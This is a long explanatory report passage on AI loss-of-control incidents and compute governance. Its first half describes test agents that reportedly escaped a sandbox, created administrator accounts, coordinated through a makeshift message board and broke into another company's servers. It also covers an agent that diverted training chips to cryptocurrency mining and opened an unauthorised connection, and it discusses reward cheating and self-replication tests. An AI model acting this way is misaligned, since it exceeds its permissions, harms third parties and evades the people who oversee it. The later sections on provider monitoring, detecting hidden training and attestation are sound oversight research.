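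In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by models. They also disabled 311 sections of Artifactory that had served as message boards. The cluster still could not be trusted, because an administrator can hide a way back in, and agents had just used what others had left behind. OpenAI therefore reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

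The alert on 19 July had no visible connection to Hugging Face. Staff made the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and they contacted the company. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

### How much computing power did OpenAI lose?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at a conference that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". According to Hindustan Times, he said that AI agents had escaped, broken into Hugging Face, then come back and taken control of a large part of OpenAI.

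OpenAI's own documents support him on the loss of control. They describe "full administrator access to a research cluster", which in practice means control of its machines. They do not support "a big chunk", because OpenAI has published neither the number of machines in the cluster nor its share of the company's computing power. OpenAI says the cluster supported its virtual machines and that customer data and products were unaffected, which suggests something much smaller than "a large part of OpenAI". But the stolen secrets included credentials for services beyond the cluster, so the agents might have reached those too.

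Russell's sequence also oversimplifies what happened. OpenAI says that the actions against its own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, and that many of the agents on 19 July came from other test runs. Still, both episodes involved Artifactory, and the later agents benefited from the earlier ones' work.

The loss can also be counted in computing power, which Russell did not mention. For up to several days, about 700 agents attacked a company using computing power that OpenAI had set aside for a test. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" just to find a way onto the internet. OpenAI owned the models and was paying for the machines, but it had not ordered this work. It has given no figure for this loss either.

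### Cryptocurrency mining on training servers

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had already reported a clearer case of diverted computing power in *Let It Flow* (2025). The paper presents ROME, a model built to carry out long tasks with software tools. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

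Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by performing large numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred over several training runs, at times when the team's records showed the agent using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started those actions.

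The team confirmed that the agent had diverted accelerators from training to mining. In another instance, the agent had opened an unauthorised remote connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Nobody had asked for either action in a prompt, and the tasks did not require them. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. It does not say how many accelerators the agent diverted, for how long, or where any money went. The account is also the team's own. The match between logs and traffic is good evidence that the agent took these actions, but weaker evidence of why it did.

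Afterwards the team built training examples in which a task contains a hidden security risk and the agent completes it safely. The team had learned of the problem from the cloud provider's firewall rather than from its own measurements of the training. OpenAI's alert of 19 July also came from an ordinary security tool, which monitored the use of credentials. Both tools worked without analysing what the model was trying to do.

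### Negligence or loss of control

Some experts reject the idea that the July agents "went rogue". In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He calls the security of the sandboxes extremely lax and says the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the Hugging Face hack an example of negligence.

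OpenAI's findings largely support them. During training, agents had earned rewards for answers they got by cheating, and they probed surrounding systems more as one of the training runs that produced the research model went on. OpenAI had also trained models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the improvised messaging grew out of that training. On the security side, agents shared a credential, and staff let a suspicious test continue in June. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

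Training had rewarded the agents for results, but OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks by the intended method and without outside help. The phrase "exactly what they were trained to do" blurs this difference. An agent that gets the reward by defeating the purpose of the test is not following anyone's order. Lax security was only part of the problem, because the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that even careful engineers could not have repaired in advance. But engineers could have kept a shared service with internet access away from agents built to break into software.

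An incident can involve both negligence and loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This definition does not depend on who is at fault. A driver whose brakes fail has lost control of the car even if the driver never had them checked. The paper also cites a scale that rates an event's severity separately from how hard it is to end. On that scale, the July incident was easy to end once OpenAI understood what was happening, and it was more serious than a minor deviation if access to another company's production servers counts as severe.

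The two explanations have different consequences for anyone who relies on these machines. If the failure was negligence, the remedies are familiar: separate credentials, working monitors, and auditors who check for both. A customer or regulator could ask for proof that these are in place. But staff must then leave no gap open while thousands of agents search for one. An OpenAI employee told TIME, as relayed by The Decoder, that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

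If the cause was training, better sandboxes are still worth having, but they don't remove the behaviour. Other developers who reward persistence and results may get similar agents. Outsiders usually cannot inspect how a company trained its model, so they would need evidence of how the model behaves when its task turns out to be impossible. The ROME episode makes this explanation hard to dismiss, since it involved a different company and a model that nobody had asked to hack anything. OpenAI seems to accept both explanations, as it has changed its training as well as its security. It calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, fears it might be the last one people get.

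It is less clear who should answer for the damage. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law depends on whether someone *knowingly* broke into a system, and that how it applies to AI agents is unsettled. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had to ask for these things, whereas accountability in the strict sense would have let him or a court demand them.

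According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since proposed that independent researchers trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, if possible, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR's own investigation at OpenAI did not cover the planned fixes.

### Could an agent copy itself to other machines?

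OpenAI could end the July events by stopping its own test runs. Its report does not list copying a model's weights among the agents' actions, so the agents still depended on the company's hardware to run. An agent that could copy itself to other machines, perhaps ones it had rented, would no longer depend on its developer's hardware.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure whether models can obtain money and machines, copy out a model's weights, install the model on new hardware and keep it running there. In the first round, models could rent cloud machines but struggled with know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity. Several abilities have improved since, though AISI says this has happened only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to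 novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported "fast increases" in self-replication capabilities, but the same qualification applies.

RepliBench tests the steps one at a time, partly with simulated payment services and cloud providers. A model that fails some of the steps probably cannot replicate by itself. But AISI points out that a model that passed every step might still fail at the whole sequence, where one error can spoil the rest. The published results for the five best models date from the third quarter of 2025, well before the July incident, so they may understate what newer models can do. In the same period, models were quickly getting better at long tasks in general. AISI found that they completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% in late 2023.

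Other evidence is thin. Uuk and colleagues rated the case for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. They considered only models available up to mid-2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes a model's tendency to replicate from its ability to, and claims the first demonstration that combines hacking with copying a complete working model.

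Hardware may be the tighter limit. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that runaway replication is "completely unrealistic" for now, because the most capable models need massive data centres and few places could host them. This probably overstates what a single copy needs. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one copy needs a few dozen chips, which is more than a hijacked office computer has but no more than many cloud customers could rent. Running thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did, takes far more chips.

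### Tests and ordinary use

OpenAI's agents were in training or under test, without the protections of its commercial products, which include standing instructions to stay within the task, filters against hacking, and a second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked systems outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software of these products. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

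OpenAI ran these experiments itself and describes them as preliminary. A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If the same reduction had applied in July, which nobody has shown, there would have been seven attackers instead of 700, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

The separation between testing and ordinary use gave customers of OpenAI's products some protection, but it gave Hugging Face none. Hugging Face's servers were in normal service, and the company had no say in which safeguards OpenAI switched off. Anthropic's tests also reached real systems. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models under test had been mistakenly connected to the internet, Hindustan Times reports. In one, a model wrongly identified a real business as its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted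 records.

Much less is known about agents working for customers. Amazon's Kiro is one disputed case. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counts reported loss-of-control incidents of all kinds. According to Hindustan Times, it counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The count can rise because agents misbehave more often, but also because more people use them or a famous incident prompts more reports.

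## What a cloud provider can know about its customers' work

Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected the traffic from ROME's training servers before the team training the model knew anything was wrong. A cloud provider inevitably learns who pays for a computation, how many chips it uses and for how long, how much power the chips draw, and how much data goes in and out. Heim and colleagues propose that providers use this information to check on AI developers, much as banks and airlines check on their customers.

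### Four roles for the provider

In this proposal, a provider would act as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, it protects a customer's model and data from theft. Providers already do this because customers expect it. Heim and colleagues consider the usual protection good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against hackers working for a state. As a record keeper, the provider records how much computing power each customer used. If a model later causes harm, investigators can use these records to trace it to whoever trained it.

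Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to compare what a customer has declared with what the machines are doing. The provider can also enforce rules by denying machines to customers who break them, such as those who fail to report a training run to the government when the law requires it.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most of this information to themselves until a regulator or a court has grounds to ask for it. Providers would report automatically only in special cases, such as a very large training run. Heim and colleagues also separate verification from enforcement. A government might use its own intelligence to decide that a provider must cut off a customer, and it might impose a fine for a violation that the provider found.

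The proposal covers only customers with enough computing power to develop or run the most capable AI models, so most of a provider's customers would never notice it.

### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six companies. They found that providers already collect most of the data needed to learn about their customers' work, because they use it to send bills, find faults and detect fraud.

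| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
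| The work itself | Program code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

The billing data are the most reliable, since a customer who understates how many chips it needs will get too few. Without the data in the last row, a provider may be able to tell that 10,000 chips have been training a model for three months, but not whether the model is learning to translate novels or to design proteins. Heim and colleagues oppose letting providers read their customers' code and data to find out. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

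### Identifying the customer

The idea of borrowing know-your-customer checks from banking is older than the four roles. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed them in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* to close a gap in US export controls. The controls barred sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the network, and US providers had no duty to verify who was renting them.

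Some members of Congress wanted to ban such rentals, but Egan and Heim argued for checks instead. A provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses and switch it off at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip or control its use. A ban would also push Chinese customers towards suppliers that the US government cannot observe.

A provider can start with the names, identity documents and bank details it already holds. For a company, it must also find the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately controls it. Banks investigate their riskiest customers more thoroughly and sometimes commission intelligence reports on them. Heim and colleagues think providers could afford to do the same because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. They also warn that AI makes it easier to forge documents convincingly.

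Checks at a single provider are technically simple, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as "near-term" rather than ready for use, mainly because providers would have to coordinate. Otherwise, a customer turned away by one provider can try another or split its work among several.

The customer might also be a program. Egan and Heim mention that an AI system might seek machines to copy itself onto, and they want providers to verify that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account. Such a check could stop an agent from opening an account, and the models in AISI's early replication tests struggled at this step. But it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026 from using the machine they took over at Modal, because that machine belonged to a real customer who would have passed any identity check.

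### Counting the computation

Once a provider knows who the customer is, it can estimate how much computation the customer has used. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The basic formula is:

operations = chips × peak rate × share of peak used × seconds

The peak rate is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Chips in a real cluster spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below that rate.

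Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the customer uses 40% of it. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is less than a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in Executive Order 14110. At the same pace, the customer would need about 289 days to reach it. The provider can rule out a violation without knowing the share of peak used, because even at full rate for all 90 days the chips would have reached only 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup>, and this customer could cross it after 29 days.

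A provider can calculate the upper limit from billing data alone. For a closer estimate, it needs measurements, such as counts of the operations the chips carried out or the power they drew. The peak rate assumed for each chip can change the result considerably. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days takes about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 34% of their peak rate. If the peak rate is taken to be a round 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the formula gives about 38,000 chips. A rule based on such estimates should therefore specify which peak rate providers must use.

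Egan and Heim prefer a threshold in total operations partly because providers already bill by the chip-hour (one chip in use for one hour). In the example, the customer used 21.6 million chip-hours and would reach the US threshold at about 69 million. A provider could set alerts at fixed fractions of that number.

The total number of operations doesn't show what the customer did with them. The same 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could have been used to train one large model or thirty small ones, or to answer millions of users. Traffic inside the cluster gives some indication, because chips that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job.

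Thresholds also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects that the EU's threshold stays fixed while the computation behind leading models keeps growing. The EU can change the number, but the law has no formula for doing so. The same paper reports that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it periodically. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) also calls for a way to update any threshold, and warns against treating it as an end in itself.

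### A training run split among several providers

Suppose the customer wants to train a model with 1.24 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is above the US threshold. It rents 10,000 chips from each of four providers for 90 days. Each provider does the calculation above, correctly gets 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> for its own share, and sees no reason to report anything because it can't see the whole run.

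In banking, structuring is when a criminal breaks a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines how structuring might work in AI. A developer could train a model in stages, moving it half-finished from one provider to the next. Seferis and Fist consider this the easiest and cheapest method because the training itself hardly changes. A developer could also use several providers at once and exchange updates between them, or disguise training as another kind of work.

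Training at several sites at once is harder because the chips have to exchange so much data. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this traffic about 500-fold, but these used models of at most a billion parameters and only four servers with eight chips each. Nobody knew whether the method would work at the largest scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that more recent advances could let developers train at that scale without a large, visible data centre.

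Seferis and Fist want providers to report large training jobs to a central body. To protect privacy, each report could carry a customer code instead of a name. In their example, the body would receive four reports with the same code, totaling 1.24 × 10<sup>26</sup>. They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical".

Their conclusion assumes that fewer than ten providers can support a leading training run, that each of them verifies its customers, and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They expect to slow secret training rather than make it impossible, and they count stretching the work to three years or more as a success because the rest of the field will have moved on. They acknowledge that providers only partly share such information today and that the main obstacle is political. Another weakness is that the customer code depends on the identity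 checks. If the developer rents through four shell companies and the providers don't discover that the companies share an owner, the central body will see four unrelated customers.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could catch training done in stages, without pooling any data, by watching the rate of computation as well as the total. If the same developer rents 40,000 chips from one provider after another, for about 22 days each, every provider again counts only 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But at that rate the chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in 72 days, and the rate alone could justify a question to the customer.

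Large violations are also harder to split among providers than small ones. A run slightly above the threshold can be split between two providers, but a run ten times the threshold needs more than ten if each is to stay below it, and there may not be that many with enough chips.

### Recognising training

All these methods require each provider to distinguish training from other work, and Heim and colleagues outline a procedure for doing so. The provider first rules out every customer whose machines are too few or too slowly connected to train a leading model. It asks the remaining customers what they intend to run, then compares their answers with measurements. In large training runs, the chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns, and send little traffic to the outside world. If the measurements are ambiguous, a person investigates.

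Earlier research had reached about 95% accuracy in sorting AI workloads. Heim and colleagues doubted that these results would hold in a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if every mistake could lead to a report to a regulator. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested such methods on customers who try to hide what they are doing.

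Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran that kind of test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips provide by default, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. None of these reveals a model's weights or training data. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to detect whether a chip was training a model.

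The researchers also spent five rounds trying to evade the classifier. In each round, they devised new ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the classifier, and retrained it on the disguises they had found. They covered 20 families of disguise. To measure how well the classifier handled unfamiliar disguises, they repeatedly left one family out of its training and tested it on that family.

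The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips at once. It did worst in the final round, when the evader knew how the previous version of the classifier worked. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on tricks of that kind that were new to it.

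Rahman and Tajdari explain these results physically. To learn from an example, a model must process it, as in inference, and then calculate how to adjust each of its weights. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. A developer can spread that energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but cannot train without it.

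Even a small error rate matters when training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training. With the study's error rates, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 20, along with about 30 other jobs, so more than half of the alarms would be false. The provider can make the classifier less sensitive, but then it will miss more training. The provider therefore has good reason to treat an alarm as grounds for a question, not as proof, especially since most training is legal. Only the calculation of total operations can show whether a run is large enough for a rule to apply.

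The largest machines in the study had eight chips, while a leading model trains on tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be easier to recognise, because of the traffic between chips, but they have not shown this at that scale. Their results hold only if nobody tampers with the measurements. A customer who rents machines would find tampering difficult, because it doesn't control the provider's software that runs beneath its own. A company that owns its data centre could report false numbers unless the chips prevented it.

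### When the provider is also the developer

That limit affects much of the industry, since Google and other developers train their models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such a company has little reason to report itself. Close partners, such as a cloud company that has invested in an AI developer, have a similar incentive to stay silent. Heim and colleagues suggest protection for whistleblowers, inspections, and operating licences that a provider could lose.

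An outside authority could also take measurements. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes placing a power meter that the operator cannot control on a building's supply cable. The chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the power rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at random. The cycle's rate drifts when a chip overheats or a connection slows down, so the paper proposes tracking it with a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone as its pitch changes.

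In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight simulated ways to hide training, only one worked. In its strongest form, it concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter would still catch at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, a developer who hid training this way also needed roughly two to four times as much computation to produce an equally good model.

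Kimpson and colleagues used power data generated by a mathematical model and have not tested the meter at a real data centre. They also point out that it detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger it. But a meter of this kind would make a regulator less dependent on the company it regulates, which the provider's own records cannot do.

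### US rules for cloud providers, and what exists elsewhere

The United States came close to making cloud providers report on some of their customers. Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used maliciously, but this duty needed a detailed regulation before it could take effect. The order's separate duty to report large clusters covered their location and total computing power, and applied only where network connections were faster than 100 gigabits per second. The 10,000 chips in the example above reach only a tenth of the order's computing speed threshold for such clusters.

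*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes a draft rule that the US Department of Commerce published on 29 January 2024. Cloud providers would have had to report training runs for models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", such as attacks that overload a website. The draft left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models those were. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small.

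These duties did not cover American customers. US developers had to report their own large training runs, but the order did not specify who would check whether the reports were true. It also did not let the government make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run merely because the finished model might be dangerous.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148. Three days later, another order announced a review of which parts the government might keep. The draft regulation was also based on an older order from Trump's first term, which the revocation left in place and which could still support identity checks on foreign customers. But in autumn 2025 Lu still described the regulation as a draft, so nobody was legally required to follow it.

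Under Executive Order 14110, the duty of cloud providers to report customers' training runs never got beyond a proposal at the time, so its practical difficulties had no chance to appear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore claims too much when it argues that the order at least demonstrated that such reporting can work in practice.

A 2024 California bill would have required testing and other precautions for models above a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

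In the European Union, the law imposes comparable duties, but mostly on AI developers rather than cloud providers. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The cloud provider has no corresponding duty to check the developer's figures.

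Heim and colleagues mention an EU directive that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to disclose their energy use, installed power and data traffic. By the earlier figures for a typical data centre, that is enough power for roughly 400 H100 chips. The directive serves environmental goals and doesn't require customers' names, but it shows that reporting requirements can apply to fairly small sites. Laws against child sexual abuse material go further by requiring providers to report illegal content.

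The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements, under which AISI tests models before release. As of April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the United States, the EU and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the computation that developers declare.

### Privacy and the US Constitution

A customer may object that even technical measurements reveal too much. A competitor or a government can use them to tell when a company began to train its next model and how large it will be. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that very detailed measurements could expose something about the customer's data. They answer that the scheme would affect a small number of large companies, that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals, and that providers could contact the authorities only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

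These limits are promises about how governments will behave, and foreign customers have reason to doubt them. Heim and colleagues themselves cite a US surveillance law under which the government ordered Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts in 2022, and a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. A scheme created for AI safety would give governments another reason to request access to customers' information.

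The U.S. Constitution may set a firmer limit. Lu considers two amendments, and her answer for each depends on what the government wants to know.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply to private companies, but Lu argues that a provider may count as an agent of the government if it has no reason of its own to monitor its customers. The courts would then ask whether the customers could reasonably expect privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose much of their protection for information they give to a company. This probably covers usage figures, which a provider needs to bill its customers. Lu thinks encrypted data are different, because a customer who encrypts them has taken active steps to keep the provider out. A general clause in the terms of service may not be enough to show that the customer agreed to a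 search.

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including the freedom not to speak. Lu treats program code as a form of expression, so she thinks it would probably be unconstitutional for the government to force a provider to write software that decrypts its customers' data. This would make the company express something against its will and against its promises to customers. The government could probably still require reports of objective figures, such as the processing power used or the length of a training run.

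Lu's distinction supports most of what Heim and colleagues propose. The formula for total operations needs only objective figures, and they too reject direct access to customers' data. The January 2024 draft is harder to defend because it would have made providers report models based on what those models might be able to do. A provider can hardly judge that without looking at the model, and Lu sees constitutional problems with forcing companies to report subjective assessments.

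Workload classification is harder to categorize because it combines objective power readings with a program's conclusion, such as "this is probably training," which is sometimes wrong. A cautious law could require providers to hand over the readings and let the regulator interpret them. The regulator would then hold more data about each customer, so the legally safer choice might be worse for privacy.

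### Cost, competition and customers who leave

Heim and colleagues expect the burden on providers to be small because most of the data already exist, though they give no estimate in dollars. The burden depends greatly on the method. Rahman and Tajdari used measurements that don't noticeably slow a chip down. They compare these with a more detailed technique that adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to a program's running time, so an hour's work takes at least 13 hours. No commercial provider could use that technique on its customers' work all the time.

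Paying people to investigate false alarms and find the owners of shell companies adds to the cost. The 2024 draft would have multiplied this work by requiring identity checks on all foreign customers. Critics said such a broad requirement would be ineffective and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of US providers. Heim and colleagues propose to check only the largest users. This answers much of the criticism, but a customer that splits its work into small enough pieces may escape the checks.

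Amazon and Microsoft can bear fixed costs more easily than a small provider can, so the rules could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Heim and colleagues expect this effect to be limited, since the rules would apply only to providers that can support jobs costing tens of millions of dollars or more. They suggest that public agencies help to develop free tools for the checks. Rival providers that exchange information about their customers may also be breaking competition law, so Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

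Some providers also compete with their customers, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. A law that required SpaceX to record in detail how Anthropic trains its models would need equally strict rules about who inside SpaceX may read the records. Reporting to an independent body with a code in place of the customer's name would do little to protect Anthropic, because SpaceX itself would collect the data.

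Customers who dislike the checks could take their work to a country without them. Egan and Heim thought in 2023 that the United States had some room to act alone, because most large cloud providers were American. But Heim and colleagues warn that rules in only one country would drive the riskiest projects to places with the least supervision. Some governments might welcome these projects, much as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinational companies.

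Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Between allies, a provider could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would avoid some conflicts over privacy. They also consider a harsher measure for countries that refuse to take part. The United States and its partners could sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their data centres, much as banks must accept certain conditions to use the US financial system. The threat works only while these countries control the supply of the best chips, and it could reduce American chip makers' sales and weaken the lead it depends on.

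## Chips that can prove or limit what they run

Chips that sign their own reports would let an outsider depend less on figures from the data centre's owner. Some are already on sale. Other proposed chips would stop working in the wrong country, in too large a group or without a current licence, but most of these have not been built.

### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. It uses two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the secret key, but cannot work out the secret key in any practical amount of time.

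Suppose a hospital wants to run an open-weight model on patient records in the cloud. Before sending any records, it wants to know what software the rented machine is running.

1. In the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. It also issues a certificate, which confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip accepts only firmware (its basic control software) with the manufacturer's signature. The hardware then measures the loaded software by computing a hash, a number of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the program produces a different hash.
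3. The hospital sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the hash and the random number into a report and signs it with the secret key.
5. The hospital, or a service it trusts, checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

Without the random number, a dishonest operator could record a good report and send it again after changing the software. Nvidia's H100 already has the fused keys, signed firmware and signed reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

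The report shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. It doesn't show that the program is safe, so somebody has to examine the code and publish its hash. The hospital also has to trust the manufacturer, which could sign false reports that pass every check if it kept copies of the secret keys.

### Keeping the operator out

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the provider's host software cannot read. The hospital first asks for an attestation report. It sends the key to the patient records only if the report passes, and it encrypts that key so that only the protected area can decrypt it. The provider can still turn the machine off and take its ordinary measurements, but it cannot read the records or the model's answers.

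The same protection would also shield a customer building a tool to attack power grids. A provider that became suspicious could not look inside the job, even with a court order. If it couldn't settle the question from its measurements, it would have to either trust the customer or cut it off.

People with physical access to protected hardware have broken its protection. The hospital can therefore rely on that protection more against other customers and remote intruders than against a provider willing to take the machine apart. A regulator is in an even weaker position, since the company it wants to check may own both the chips and the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that chips for this purpose should aim to make tampering evident, since no design can rule it out. Nuclear inspectors work on the same principle, which requires someone to visit the site and check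 for tampering.

### Proving one fact about a secret job

Protected hardware can also reveal a single fact about a job while keeping the rest hidden. Suppose a developer must show a regulator that its model passed a safety test. Both read the code of a test program and agree to use it. The developer loads the program and the model into the protected area, where the program runs the test and outputs "passed". The chip signs this result together with the program's hash. The regulator then knows that the agreed program gave this result, without learning anything about the model's weights.

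In principle, the same method could let a developer prove that it had not used a forbidden dataset, or that a training run had stayed below a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this use as needing research, mainly because the protection covered only jobs on one accelerator, while a large training run needs thousands. The paper takes that limit from an earlier study, which mentions Nvidia's plans to remove it, so the newest chips may not have it.

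A harder problem is that a signed report covers only the chip that signed it. A developer could present reports of permitted work from 10,000 chips and train the forbidden model on 10,000 others. To prove that it hadn't trained the model, the developer would have to account for all the computing time on every chip it has, and the regulator would need a reliable register of who owns which chips. Building this register would take engineering work but no new science.

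An inspector can also check the training after the fact. The developer regularly saves snapshots of the model's weights and a record of the data used. The inspector picks two neighbouring snapshots, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later one. In a version by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, firmware on the chip takes a hash of each snapshot during training, which makes it hard to invent a training history later. The inspector would still need a computer that both sides trust, and nobody has yet worked out a version that is both provably secure and efficient.

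### The 2024 proposal for governable chips

Much of the debate about restrictions goes back to a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for a "secure, governable" chip that would need valid authorisation to run. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, CNAS said that versions of the technology already existed but needed hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that every leading AI chip had the mechanism.

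Aarne and colleagues, who wrote the CNAS proposal, estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the mechanism fully, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If a company began in January 2027, the system would start to matter between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, older chips without the mechanism would continue to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which reports these estimates, warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, and a restriction that only some manufacturers build in is easy to avoid.

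The paper grades 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use:

- **Currently deployable:** working systems or prototypes exist.
- **Near-term:** engineers could build it without new research.
- **Requires R&D:** it is technically plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
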